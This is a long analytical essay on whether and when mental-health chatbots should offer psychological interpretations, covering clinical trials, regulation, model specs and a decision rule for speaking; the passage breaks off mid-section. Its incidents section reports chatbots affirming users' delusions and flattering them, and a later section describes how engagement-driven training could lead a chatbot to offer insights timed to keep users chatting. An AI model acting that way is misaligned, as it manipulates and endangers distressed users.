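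Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the best-known of these trials. Researchers randomly assigned 106 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use Therabot, and 104 to go without it. After eight weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with anxiety. Users also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

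The percentages compare users with themselves at the start, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Comparing users with the people who didn't have the chatbot is more informative. From that comparison, Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, puts the effect on depression at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. He also notes that everyone in the trial knew whether they had the chatbot, and that such trials mostly recruit motivated people who aren't in crisis.

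The Therabot team had an unusually good chance to study interpretations. Therabot's lead developer, Nick Jacobson, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the researchers monitored every message in near real time. Users talked with Therabot for six hours on average, and for more than 600 hours in total.

But the researchers were checking whether the replies followed good therapeutic practice. According to Dartmouth's account, they didn't often see replies that fell short, and more than 90% of an earlier version's replies had met the standard. The account doesn't include a count of interpretations. A reviewer would probably also approve a tactful but wrong interpretation, since the transcript doesn't contain the true reason for anyone's behaviour.

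Therabot seldom seems to offer interpretations, judging by what its developers say. They trained it on examples of cognitive behavioural therapy, and Jacobson says that if a socially anxious person avoids people, it will try exposure, which means facing the feared situation in small steps. The woman who cancelled on Maya might get a plan for a short coffee instead of a theory about rejection. Dartmouth's sample reply to someone who feels overwhelmed, "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way", is a probe for insight.

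Therabot handles users' feelings about it in the same way. Jacobson says that if someone writes "I love you", it asks what makes the person feel that way and doesn't return the affection. Ulberg and colleagues would count this as a mild transference intervention, because the chatbot asks about the relationship without explaining it.

These are the developers' own examples, so they may not be typical. The trial also used versions of Therabot built on Falcon and Llama 2, which are much older than the models that offered interpretations in one of every seven turns when they led sessions with simulated clients. If the examples are typical, the results mainly support a chatbot that asks people about themselves and gives them things to try.

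### Larger trials and their comparison groups

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report a much larger trial from 2026. They randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot platform called Kai, to in-person group therapy or to a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety, measured on a scale from 0 to 21, had fallen 2.17 points more among Kai users than in group therapy and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Depression also fell more among Kai users than on the waiting list, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not.

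The two figures for anxiety are almost the same, so group therapy seems to have reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Doing better than this group therapy is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* adds that students reported their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up.

The trial's main outcomes do not cover what Kai told students about their motives. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, reports no serious adverse effects, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. By a standard approximation, if none of *n* people has a bad outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 336 students who had Kai, that is 0.9%, or about one in 110.

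Kai also had human support staff on call around the clock, according to EurekAlert!, and the system alerted them to signs of acute distress. The staff may have prevented some harm that a chatbot alone would not have. Researchers running a trial also would not count it as a serious adverse effect if a chatbot's remark about a user's motives left her ashamed for an evening.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested software from the company Limbic that adds clinical reasoning to an ordinary language model. In a randomized trial, 227 people had a live session with a plain model, a model with Limbic's software or a licensed therapist. Then 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of competence in cognitive therapy, without knowing which of the three had conducted each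 session.

According to Limbic's summary, its software outscored both the plain models and the human therapists, including on avoiding harm. Users rated the alliance about equally for the software and the therapists. But one skill on the scale is guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help the client reach a conclusion. A chatbot can score well on that skill by asking questions instead of interpreting. The clinicians also rated harm from transcripts, which wouldn't show that a client was upset afterward.

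Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Of those with the most exposure to the clinical software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The app used the software most in structured therapy sessions, so the first group had probably also done more therapy, and may have been more determined to get better. These differences could explain the higher recovery rate, and the outcome studies of interpretations have the same problem.

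Another study, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, also rated live sessions. The chatbots were remarkably empathic but struggled to adapt techniques to the individual user. That is a bad sign for interpretation, since an interpretation has to fit the particular person.

Some trials compare a chatbot with something that can't offer interpretations. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) gave adults with anxiety or depression either another Limbic app or PDF workbooks. People engaged with the app more, but after six weeks it was only as safe and effective as the workbooks. Any interpretations the app may have offered brought no clear extra benefit.

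*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes two trials that come close to comparing a probe for insight with a reflection. Both compared MYLO, a program whose questions are meant to help people see a problem differently, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's words back into questions. MYLO had no reliable advantage for depression, but the result is too imprecise to rule one out. The estimate slightly favoured ELIZA, with a 95% confidence interval running from a large advantage for ELIZA to a moderate one for MYLO.

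Kuta and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between a therapeutic chatbot and a general one, although they think their trial may have been too small and too short. A meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots found an average benefit for depression of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a stricter analysis couldn't rule out zero benefit. Yesil (2026) summarises the meta-analysis in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* and adds that 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias, and that the trials reported little about safety and seldom followed people for more than three months.

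### Users like the chatbot before they agree on its job

Alliance scores matter because of the advice to wait for a strong alliance before interpreting. According to *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, chatbot users rate the overall alliance at about 3.36 out of 5 on average and the bond at 3.80. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found higher scores, 3.64 and 3.98, among people who had installed the Wysa app within the previous five days.

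The questionnaire gives equal weight to the bond, agreement on goals and agreement on tasks. The average for goals and tasks together is therefore

(3 × overall score − bond score) / 2

which gives about 3.1 for chatbots in general and 3.5 for Wysa. In both cases users like the chatbot more than they agree with it about what they are doing together. A chatbot that waited only for a good bond could start interpreting within the week, before the user had agreed to anything of the kind.

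Wysa's scores rose further over the next three days, but only 226 of the 1,205 users answered the second time. A user whom Wysa had annoyed on the second day probably wouldn't have answered again. The researchers also read transcripts for signs that users were bonding with Wysa, which is different from finding out which of its remarks put people off.

In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger alliance also improved more. As with human therapists, the improvement may have come first.

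### People who ask a general assistant about themselves

Far more people get support from general assistants than from products like Therabot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. The range is wide partly because some surveys covered the general population and others only people who already used chatbots. These estimates don't cover the replies people get when they ask for support.

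Companies that run chatbots can see the replies their chatbots give. In June 2025, Anthropic published an automated analysis of conversations with its model Claude. About 2.9% were emotional conversations, such as counselling or companionship. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually to protect the user's wellbeing. Users' language became slightly more positive as conversations went on.

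Pushing back meant resisting what the user wanted, for example by refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice. The analysis doesn't measure how often Claude interprets, because an interpretation such as "You cancel because you give so much to other people" doesn't push back against anything. More positive language doesn't prove that users felt understood, because flattery also cheers people up.

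Interviews give more direct evidence of how users interpret the replies. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) draws on several interview studies. In one, none of the participants had first used a chatbot for their mental health, and several had started with programming. Some later used chatbots to confirm their own psychiatric diagnoses or to diagnose other people. A participant in another study described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

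If the woman asked whether Maya was a narcissist, the chatbot would be interpreting someone who had no chance to object.

Pendse and colleagues argue that chatbot users miss the explanation a therapist normally gives before treatment starts, which covers what kind of help is on offer, how it works and what to do if it isn't helping. Someone who asks a chatbot about spreadsheets and then, in the same chat, about her marriage gets no such explanation, so she may not realise that the chatbot's remark about her motives is only a guess.

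Research reviewed by Pendse and colleagues suggests that distressed people jump to conclusions more easily, find it harder to reflect on new information and tend to read neutral information as being about themselves. A chatbot may offer a general fact about avoidance as psychoeducation, but a distressed user could read it as an interpretation of her own behavior. A researcher counting interpretations in the transcript would miss it.

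Studies of companion chatbot logs have mostly looked for harms other than mistaken or unwelcome explanations of the user. Renwen Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on a Reddit forum, and sorted the harmful behaviour into six categories, including harassment, verbal abuse and violations of privacy. None of the categories is specifically for such explanations. Users also chose which excerpts to post, and few would share a chatbot's accurate but dull remark about them.

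Heavy use recorded in chatbot logs is an ambiguous sign of distress. In a year-long trial with 400 pregnant women and new parents, those who used a maternal health chatbot more were also more anxious. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, notes that anxious people may have turned to it more often. It was not a therapy chatbot, and giving randomly chosen participants access to it made no difference to their anxiety.

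### When people took the explanation as fact

In the best-known incidents, people believed everything the chatbot told them. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a New York accountant who had first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. After a difficult breakup, he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. When he later accused it of lying, it said it had manipulated him and twelve other people, and he believed that too.

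In a psychiatric case report, Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became ill again, having stopped the antipsychotic medication, restarted prescribed stimulants and kept using chatbots. She had also been taking stimulants and sleeping badly before the first episode, so nobody can say how much of her illness was due to the chatbot.

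Brinsa, in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, summarises a California lawsuit, which gives one side's account. According to the suit, a man told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. The suit alleges that the model treated his manic episode as a spiritual calling, affirmed that he was Jesus and continued after he had survived an overdose. If this is accurate, the man had already explained his state correctly, and the model replaced his explanation with a wrong one.

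Not every such case involves an interpretation. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* attributes these delusions to chatbots that affirm or encourage a person's grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Enthusiastically repeating someone's belief can do harm, but it doesn't add a new meaning, as telling an accountant that he is a special kind of soul does. None of these cases involves a chatbot that told someone about a hidden trauma, so the warning from the memory experiments is still supported only by laboratory evidence.

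These incidents show a weakness in judging an interpretation by the user's next messages. A user with a growing delusion may show all the usual signs of making good use of an idea, such as adding his own examples. When the idea gives the user a special identity or mission, the user's enthusiasm should count as a warning sign.

Incidents like these can show that a kind of harm is possible. Diel, Torous and colleagues reviewed 119 papers for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026). They listed 22 types of harm, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), but concluded that it is still unclear how often even well-known faults such as flattery occur, or how they affect users.

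### Interpretations that reach a therapist

A client might also tell her therapist that, according to ChatGPT, she fears abandonment. The therapist, who knows her from other conversations, could then ask how this came up and whether it fits, which someone reading only the chat log could not do.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Mediators*, interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups in China to learn what makes trust difficult in therapy and how a chatbot might help. They suggest that a chatbot could help clients put feelings into words and clear up misunderstandings with their therapists. The study is a better source of ideas for such a chatbot than of evidence about interpretations that clients have already received.

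Even a careful survey of therapists would miss the many users who have no therapist, and it would depend on clients bringing the subject up. A woman who quickly dismissed the remark about Maya has no reason to mention it, and one who found it humiliating may prefer not to. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by asking patients directly when they first come to a clinic, as the German researchers did about chatbot use.

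### Why nobody can calculate a rate of harm

Each of these sources leaves out some people or events, and the omissions don't all point the same way.

| Source | What it tends to miss | Likely effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | People in crisis, people who don't want a chatbot, people who drop out | Chatbots look safer than they are for the public |
| Alliance ratings in apps | Users who left before the questionnaire | The relationship looks stronger |
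| Companies' conversation logs | What happens after the chat | Delayed harm and delayed benefit both disappear |
| Interviews with users | People who felt misread and stopped | Chatbots look more insightful |
| Posts on forums | Ordinary replies | Brilliant remarks and terrible ones both look common |
| News reports and lawsuits | People who ignored the explanation or gained from it, and harm that nobody traced to a chatbot | Harm looks severe, and its frequency stays unknown |
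| Therapists' accounts | People without a therapist, clients who keep it to themselves | Could go either way |

The rate of harm per interpretation is the number of interpretations that caused harm divided by the number that chatbots gave. News reports describe a few harmful cases but don't give the total number of interpretations, so the rate can't be calculated from them. Suppose one chatbot gives a million interpretations and 300 of them do harm, while another gives 10,000 and 30 do harm. The first would be in the news ten times as often, even though each of its interpretations would be one-tenth as likely to hurt someone.

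A company could estimate the bottom of the fraction by having a model label interpretations in its logs, but the estimate would be rough because experts often disagree about what counts as one. The top is harder to estimate because the company would have to know that the interpretation caused the harm. If the woman feels worse on the evening after the remark about Maya, it may be because she had just missed dinner with a friend. To tell whether the remark was the cause, the company would need to know how she would have felt if the chatbot had only asked her a question.

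## How a chatbot could decide whether and when to interpret

Nobody knows how often chatbots' interpretations do harm, but a chatbot still has to reply when the woman writes that she cancelled on Maya. Its options depend first on where she lives, what kind of chatbot she is using and what rules its maker has set.

### Laws on AI therapy, emotion recognition and companions

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on August 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). Under the Act, nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic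 decisions, talk with clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states".

These limits cover much more than interpretations. The Act defines therapeutic communication to include talking with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts and feelings. A therapist in Chicago therefore couldn't let a chatbot send even the plain reflection about waiting two days. Software that estimated a client's readiness from her messages might also count as detecting a mental state.

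The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It is unclear whether a companion chatbot qualifies, but a company that sells its product as a friend has a better chance of avoiding the Act than one that sells it as treatment. So the law may restrict interpretation more for users who asked for psychological help than for those who only wanted company.

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces and voices. Since February 2025, it has barred employers and schools from using emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month treat how people type as biometric data, but not what they write. A chatbot in Europe could therefore use the woman's words to guess that she felt hurt. If it used her typing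 rhythm, the company would have to tell her, and the Act would classify the system as high-risk.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, and California requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors. Pendse and colleagues suggest that research on how users make sense of chatbots' replies could inform rules of this kind. Neither law covers whether a companion may offer an adult a psychological interpretation, such as why she cancels on her friends.

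### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on October 29, 2026, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

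A model can infer something about the woman without telling her. If three weeks of messages suggest that slow replies upset her, it could use this when helping her write to Maya, perhaps by suggesting a message that proposes a definite time. It interprets only when it presents the guess to her as an explanation of her behaviour. Guidance on using context supports using the guess to shape its help much more clearly than it supports offering her that explanation.

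In 2025 the Spec's style guidance still told models not to make unprompted personal comments when a user had only implied a sensitive trait, such as a medical condition. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in the October update. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The message about Maya is a difficult case because the chatbot could support the woman's agency either by offering her an explanation or by leaving her to find one.

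Similarly, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should consider the deeper goals behind a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Principles like these don't specify how sure a chatbot should be before it offers an interpretation.

### A rule for speaking

The remark that the woman cancels before Maya can turn her down could be true and useful, true but too early, or false. A simple rule weighs these outcomes against each other:

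value of speaking = p·r·B − p(1 − r)·D − (1 − p)·E

- p is the chance that the claim is true.
- r is the chance that she can use it now, if it is true.
- B is the benefit of a true claim that she can use.
- D is the cost of a true claim made too early.
- E is the cost of a false claim.

Saying nothing has a value of zero. Suppose that B is 10, D is 6 and E is 12, so that a false interpretation does slightly more harm than a true and timely one does good, and a premature one does half as much harm as a false one. Nobody has measured these values, and they only illustrate how the rule works.

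| Outcome | p = 0.6, r = 0.5 | p = 0.85, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True and useful | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 |
| True but too early | 0.30 × −6 = −1.8 | 0.17 × −6 = −1.0 |
| False | 0.40 × −12 = −4.8 | 0.15 × −12 = −1.8 |
| Value of speaking | −3.6 | 4.0 |

In the first case the chatbot thinks the claim is more likely true than false, but should still keep it to itself. Setting the value of speaking to zero and solving for p gives the certainty it needs:

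p = E / (r·B − (1 − r)·D + E)

The next table shows how this changes with her readiness, and what happens if a false claim costs twice as much.

| Chance that she can use a true claim now (r) | Certainty needed if E = 12 | Certainty needed if E = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

If r is below D / (B + D), which is 0.375 here, speaking has a negative value even when the claim is certainly true. Freud and Winnicott both thought that a correct interpretation could do harm if it came too soon, and the rule gives the same result for any D above zero. Even if she were certain to be able to use a true claim, the chatbot would need to be at least 55% sure the claim was true before making it.

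Since the chatbot has only three anecdotes, an estimate of 0.6 may already be too high. If it is overconfident and estimates p at 0.85 when p is really 0.6, and r is 0.8, it calculates an expected gain of 4.0 from speaking but loses 0.7 on average.

D and E also differ between people. Someone who tends to turn criticism against herself may hear even a gentle remark as proof that she ruins everything, so both should be higher for her. For an interpretation that gives a user a secret mission or special identity, E is so large that no realistic level of confidence would justify offering it.

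### Asking first, or waiting

The chatbot can also ask a question instead of interpreting. Suppose p is 0.6 and r is 0.8, so interpreting now is worth −0.7. The chatbot asks, "What did you make of those two days?" Suppose she would mention feeling unwanted 70% of the time if the idea is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong.

She then mentions it in half of all cases (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5). If she does, p rises to 0.84 by Bayes' rule, and interpreting becomes worth 3.8. If she doesn't, the chatbot drops the idea. Asking first is worth about 1.9 on average, minus any annoyance the question causes. Asking may also make the interpretation unnecessary. If she answers, "I figured she'd gone off me, so I got in first," she has explained it herself, and the chatbot only has to show that it has understood.

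Waiting makes sense when the idea is probably right but she doesn't seem ready to hear it. With p at 0.85 and r at 0.7, speaking is worth 2.6. If r later rose to 0.8, it would be worth 4.0, so waiting is better only if the chance of that rise is at least about two in three. That may well happen with someone who writes every evening, but probably not with someone who opened an assistant to draft an email. Waiting also gives her a chance to reach the idea on her own, which the calculation leaves out.

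### From the rule to a conversation

No chatbot can know p and r to two decimal places. It would be more realistic to turn the rule into steps that catch the commonest ways of getting it wrong:

1. Early on, ask what she wants from the conversation, for example whether it should just listen or also mention patterns it notices.
2. Before interpreting, find the messages that support the idea and at least one other explanation that would fit them. If the other explanation fits as well, ask a question that could distinguish between the two.
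3. Look for signs of readiness in her last few messages. "Why do I keep doing this?" is a good sign. A curt reply, or a brush-off after a sympathetic remark, is a reason to wait.
4. Offer one idea as a guess, in one or two sentences.
5. Ask what the guess gets wrong. "Does that resonate?" is too easy to answer with a polite yes.
6. If she rejects the idea or changes the subject, let it go. If she seems hurt or annoyed, admit having jumped to an explanation and ask what would help more. Return to the idea only if she does, or if she later says something that really changes the odds.

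For the first step, Pendse and colleagues suggest role induction, the kind of introduction therapists give before treatment. When a conversation turns personal, a chatbot could describe its role and limits, ask what kind of support the user wants and store the answer as a standing instruction. Under the Illinois Act, accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent to AI in recorded therapy sessions, and clients can withdraw their consent later. A companion chatbot could meet the same standard with one clear question and a setting the user can change.

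The question about roles is part of a larger proposal that Pendse and colleagues call reflective interpretability. They propose that users should be able to understand how a reply came about, know the limits of the support, and get help reflecting on replies instead of taking them as instructions. The chatbot could add to its guess about the woman, "I'm going by three evenings you've told me about, and I've only heard your side," which would help her judge the guess and give her good reasons to doubt it.

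Showing her the model's full reasoning could have the opposite effect. Pendse and colleagues warn that distressed users might feel pathologised or manipulated if they read that the model's next step is to persuade them to change their beliefs. Extra detail can also make a reply seem more authoritative than it is. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that every added question creates friction, and that people like chatbots for support partly because it is so easy to start. One question about her preferences is probably worth the friction, but a consent form before every remark would drive people away.

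Her preferences may also change. Pendse and colleagues compare responding to these changes with how psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose, using regular feedback from the patient. After a few interpretations, the chatbot could ask whether she wants more or fewer of them. Pendse and colleagues also want users to be able to complain about distressing replies to a team that investigates and responds. Complaints would help a company find interpretations that hurt people who then stopped replying.

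### What the interpretation tool leaves out

Baldo and colleagues gave models ten moves, with detailed guidance for each. They recommend interpreting when several pieces of information fit together, or when the person seems stuck or keeps repeating something. The model should be tentative, stick to what the person has shared, make clear what it is connecting, and keep the interpretation no more complicated than the evidence supports. It should also explicitly invite the person to correct the interpretation.

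A reply that follows this guidance might be "You'd wanted to see her, so I wonder if two days without an answer felt like a no. What am I missing?" Models that call the interpretation tool also receive instructions to write at most two sentences, do one thing per turn and avoid quoting the person word for word. Avoiding exact quotations makes the woman less likely to feel watched.

Nearly all this guidance is about whether the interpretation is likely to be right, so it helps with p in the rule but does little for r. Under the guidance for challenges, models should hold back when trust or shared understanding is limited, and drop the point if the person doesn't engage. The guidance for interpretations has neither instruction. Adding both would be an easy improvement, especially since the same models offered interpretations in one turn out of seven when they led sessions.

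Baldo and colleagues' guidance for repair would also fit the sixth step. The model briefly names what seems to have gone wrong, takes responsibility for its part, and asks a question or offers a change, doing only one of these in each turn. Baldo and colleagues also warn against using repair repeatedly to avoid difficult but productive subjects, as a chatbot might if it apologised whenever the user hesitated.

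### Three ways to build it

If a model has to choose a move before it writes, developers can apply the rule at that point. With Baldo and colleagues' tools, at least one of four attempts matched the clinician's move in 63% of turns, up from 55%. But the tools didn't reduce how often models interpreted when leading the conversation, so offering a list of moves isn't enough by itself.

A stricter tool could require the messages that support the idea, a rival explanation and a record of the user's permission before allowing an interpretation. Baldo and colleagues already require the model to fill in a short text field when it calls the tool for showing understanding. That tool's description also includes a useful test of whether the person could have said the same thing about themselves. If not, the model should treat the reply as an interpretation.

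The same model would fill in the fields and write the interpretation, so it could pass the check by supplying a weak rival explanation. A second model given only the user's messages would provide a more independent check, but both models could still make the same mistaken assumptions about people who cancel plans.

Experts can instead write parts of the conversation themselves. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that encouraged physical activity. In an online experiment with 43 people, language models that followed experts' scripts did better than both a fully scripted chatbot and an unguided language model on measures such as empathy and relevance. In a second study, 21 people used the chatbots for ten days. One model had only the experts' key topics and questions, and chose a strategy, such as asking or reflecting, before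 writing each reply. It seemed to work about as well as a model with the full script, but needed less than 40% of the expert-written material.

With 21 people, a sizeable difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Encouraging someone to walk more is also very different from explaining why she avoids her friends, and no expert can write that explanation in advance for a woman they have never met. But experts could script what the chatbot says before and after the explanation, including how it asks permission, how it invites her to correct it, and the first sentence of a repair. Those parts need little improvisation and do the most damage if they go wrong.

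A third approach comes from health apps that try to send support when people can use it. Researchers call these just-in-time adaptive interventions, and call a person's ability to receive and use support at a given moment "receptivity." In 2021, Varun Mishra and colleagues tested models of receptivity in Ally, a chatbot that coached people to walk more. The models used each person's situation to predict good moments for a message. Sending messages at those moments increased receptivity by up to 40% compared with sending them at random times, and a version that kept learning about each user improved during the study.

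Receptivity in that study mostly meant noticing and answering a message, so the models predicted whether someone was free to chat about their step count. People need to be free to chat before they can use an interpretation, but the woman may answer within seconds on a quiet evening and still be far from ready to think about rejection. Such a model could stop a personal agent from raising the subject while she is at work. To predict readiness, developers would need to train a model on what people do with interpretations. If they trained it on whether people agree, it would learn to find the moments when users are most compliant.

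These routes can work together, although nobody has tested the combination. A receptivity model could rule out bad moments, a tool with conditions could block weak interpretations, and scripts could handle permission and repair.

### Therapeutic and companion chatbots

The same rule leads to different behaviour in different products, partly because a companion's user hasn't agreed to work on a problem. If she feels judged by the companion, she may also lose a confidant, so a false claim probably does more harm. In the example with E at 24 and r at 0.8, the companion would need to be 78% sure instead of 64%.

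| Situation | Therapeutic chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| She reports a third cancelled plan | Ask about the two days, and interpret if her answer supports the idea | Respond to the evening first, then ask whether she wants its thoughts |
| She asks, "Why do I keep doing this?" | Offer the idea as a guess | The same, since her question gives permission this once |
| She returns after four days of silence | Ask whether its last reply put her off | Welcome her back, with no theory about why she left |
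| She says goodnight | Say goodnight, and keep the idea for next time | Say goodnight |

Therapeutic and companion chatbots differ most when the user returns after a silence. A therapeutic chatbot has a reason to ask about a possible rupture, which could interfere with treatment. A companion's maker benefits when she feels bad about having been away, so asking "Did you pull back because we were getting close?" serves the company at least as much as her. General assistants should mostly behave like the companion in the table and start by finishing the email she asked for.

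### Interpreting without a mind

Some clinicians would object that a system that can't understand minds shouldn't interpret them. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (Yirmiya and Fonagy, 2025) makes the most developed case for this objection. Fonagy helped create mentalization-based treatment, which aims to improve people's ability to understand their own and others' mental states. In this account, therapy works largely through epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from someone who seems to have understood you. A chatbot only simulates understanding, so a person who trusts it in this way is trusting something that doesn't care about her.

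Yirmiya and Fonagy also doubt that a chatbot can take part in a real rupture and repair. When a therapist misreads a patient, one mind has failed to understand another, and the two people can work out how it happened. Yirmiya and Fonagy regard a chatbot's misreading as a mechanical error. Finally, they fear that users will accept a chatbot's statements about them like a calculator's answer, without thinking about how the chatbot produced them.

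The last point is a good reason for caution, and the cases of people who believed what ChatGPT told them about their destiny support it. But the other two arguments aren't specific to interpretations. If a chatbot can't understand the woman, its sympathetic reflections are as hollow as its theories, and the consistent conclusion would be the one Illinois reached for professional settings. An interpretation can also be true of her regardless of what produced it. Researchers can find out whether she benefits from it, or from an apology that no person stands behind.

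Yirmiya and Fonagy think it would be unethical to ignore the possible benefits of chatbots, and suggest that imagining a chatbot's mind might exercise the ability to understand other people. They would rather see AI assist therapists, for instance by pointing out a double meaning in a client's words, so that the therapist could decide whether to say anything.

They propose that chatbots label their statements as high, medium or low confidence so that users don't accept them blindly. This could backfire for interpretations, because a "high confidence" label next to a remark about her fear of rejection would look like a test result, even though the remark would still be based on three anecdotes. Naming those anecdotes and offering another explanation would better help her judge the remark for herself.

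### The cost of keeping quiet

The opposite objection is that a cautious chatbot leaves harmful habits alone. If the woman keeps cancelling, she may have few friends left by next year, and a chatbot that only sympathises may have made cancelling more comfortable. The rule can account for this by counting the harm of silence instead of setting it to zero. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.5, that harm would have to exceed 3.6 before speaking became the better choice, which seems unlikely over a single evening but possible over six months.

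By then, though, the chatbot would have had many chances to ask, and its estimates should have changed. It can also point out that this is the third time she has cancelled, without suggesting why she cancels. This raises the problem using only what she has told it. Patterson and Forgatch's experiments suggest that even this may meet some resistance, but she could object only to the chatbot's bringing it up.

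Pendse and colleagues discuss another option from crisis care, the advance directive, in which a person writes down while well how they want others to treat them in a crisis. They suggest that chatbot users could describe in advance their warning signs, people they trust and the kind of help they would want. The woman could do this for a much smaller problem by telling the chatbot, "If I start hiding from everyone again, say so." She would then have asked for the remark, even if it annoyed her on the day.

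When someone is in danger, the chatbot should respond to the danger directly rather than interpret or stay silent. If a user writes that he has stopped his medication because he has a divine mission, the chatbot should disagree plainly and steer him towards a doctor or someone he trusts. A theory about why he needs to feel special would waste time, and he might add it to the delusion.

### Insights that keep people talking

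The third objection concerns the company's motives. Pendse and colleagues cite research on chatbot designs that encourage people to keep chatting, including replies that are quicker and more agreeable than other people's. Yirmiya and Fonagy warn that profit-driven systems could exploit people's readiness to trust anyone who seems to understand them. Personal insights would be very effective at keeping people chatting, because a remark like "I think I've noticed something about why you keep cancelling" is hard to walk away from.

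In the rule, this means adding the company's benefit to the user's. Suppose an interpretation is worth −3.6 to the woman but keeps her in the app for another hour, which the company values at 5. The total is 1.4, so a chatbot trained to maximize this total would offer the interpretation. It would also learn to offer insights just as she is about to leave. Training a model to lengthen conversations could be enough to produce this behavior, even if nobody at the company planned it.

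Tentative wording and invitations to correct the chatbot offer no protection here, since they may keep her talking even longer. Rules might help a little. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but proving that one well-timed remark caused such harm would be hard. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a friend who cares about us is engaging, which is a good standard but hard for anyone outside the company to check.

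A company could commit to keeping time spent in the app out of the training signal for interpretations, blocking interpretations after a user says goodbye, and never sending one as a notification. It could also let outside auditors check whether interpretations cluster around the moments when people usually leave. If a company earns more the longer users stay and won't accept such limits, its companion chatbot should interpret only when a user asks it to.

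## How the timing of a chatbot's interpretations could be tested

A company that accepted such limits would still have to find out whether its chatbot offers interpretations at good moments. Reading its transcripts is the cheapest way. Randomly assigning replies to real users is the most informative, but it costs far more and could upset people, so it makes sense to catch the obvious failures first.

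### Counting interpretations when experts disagree

The five psychologists who labelled transcripts for Baldo and colleagues agreed much less on interpretations (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45) than on questions (0.71). The formula behind these figures is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

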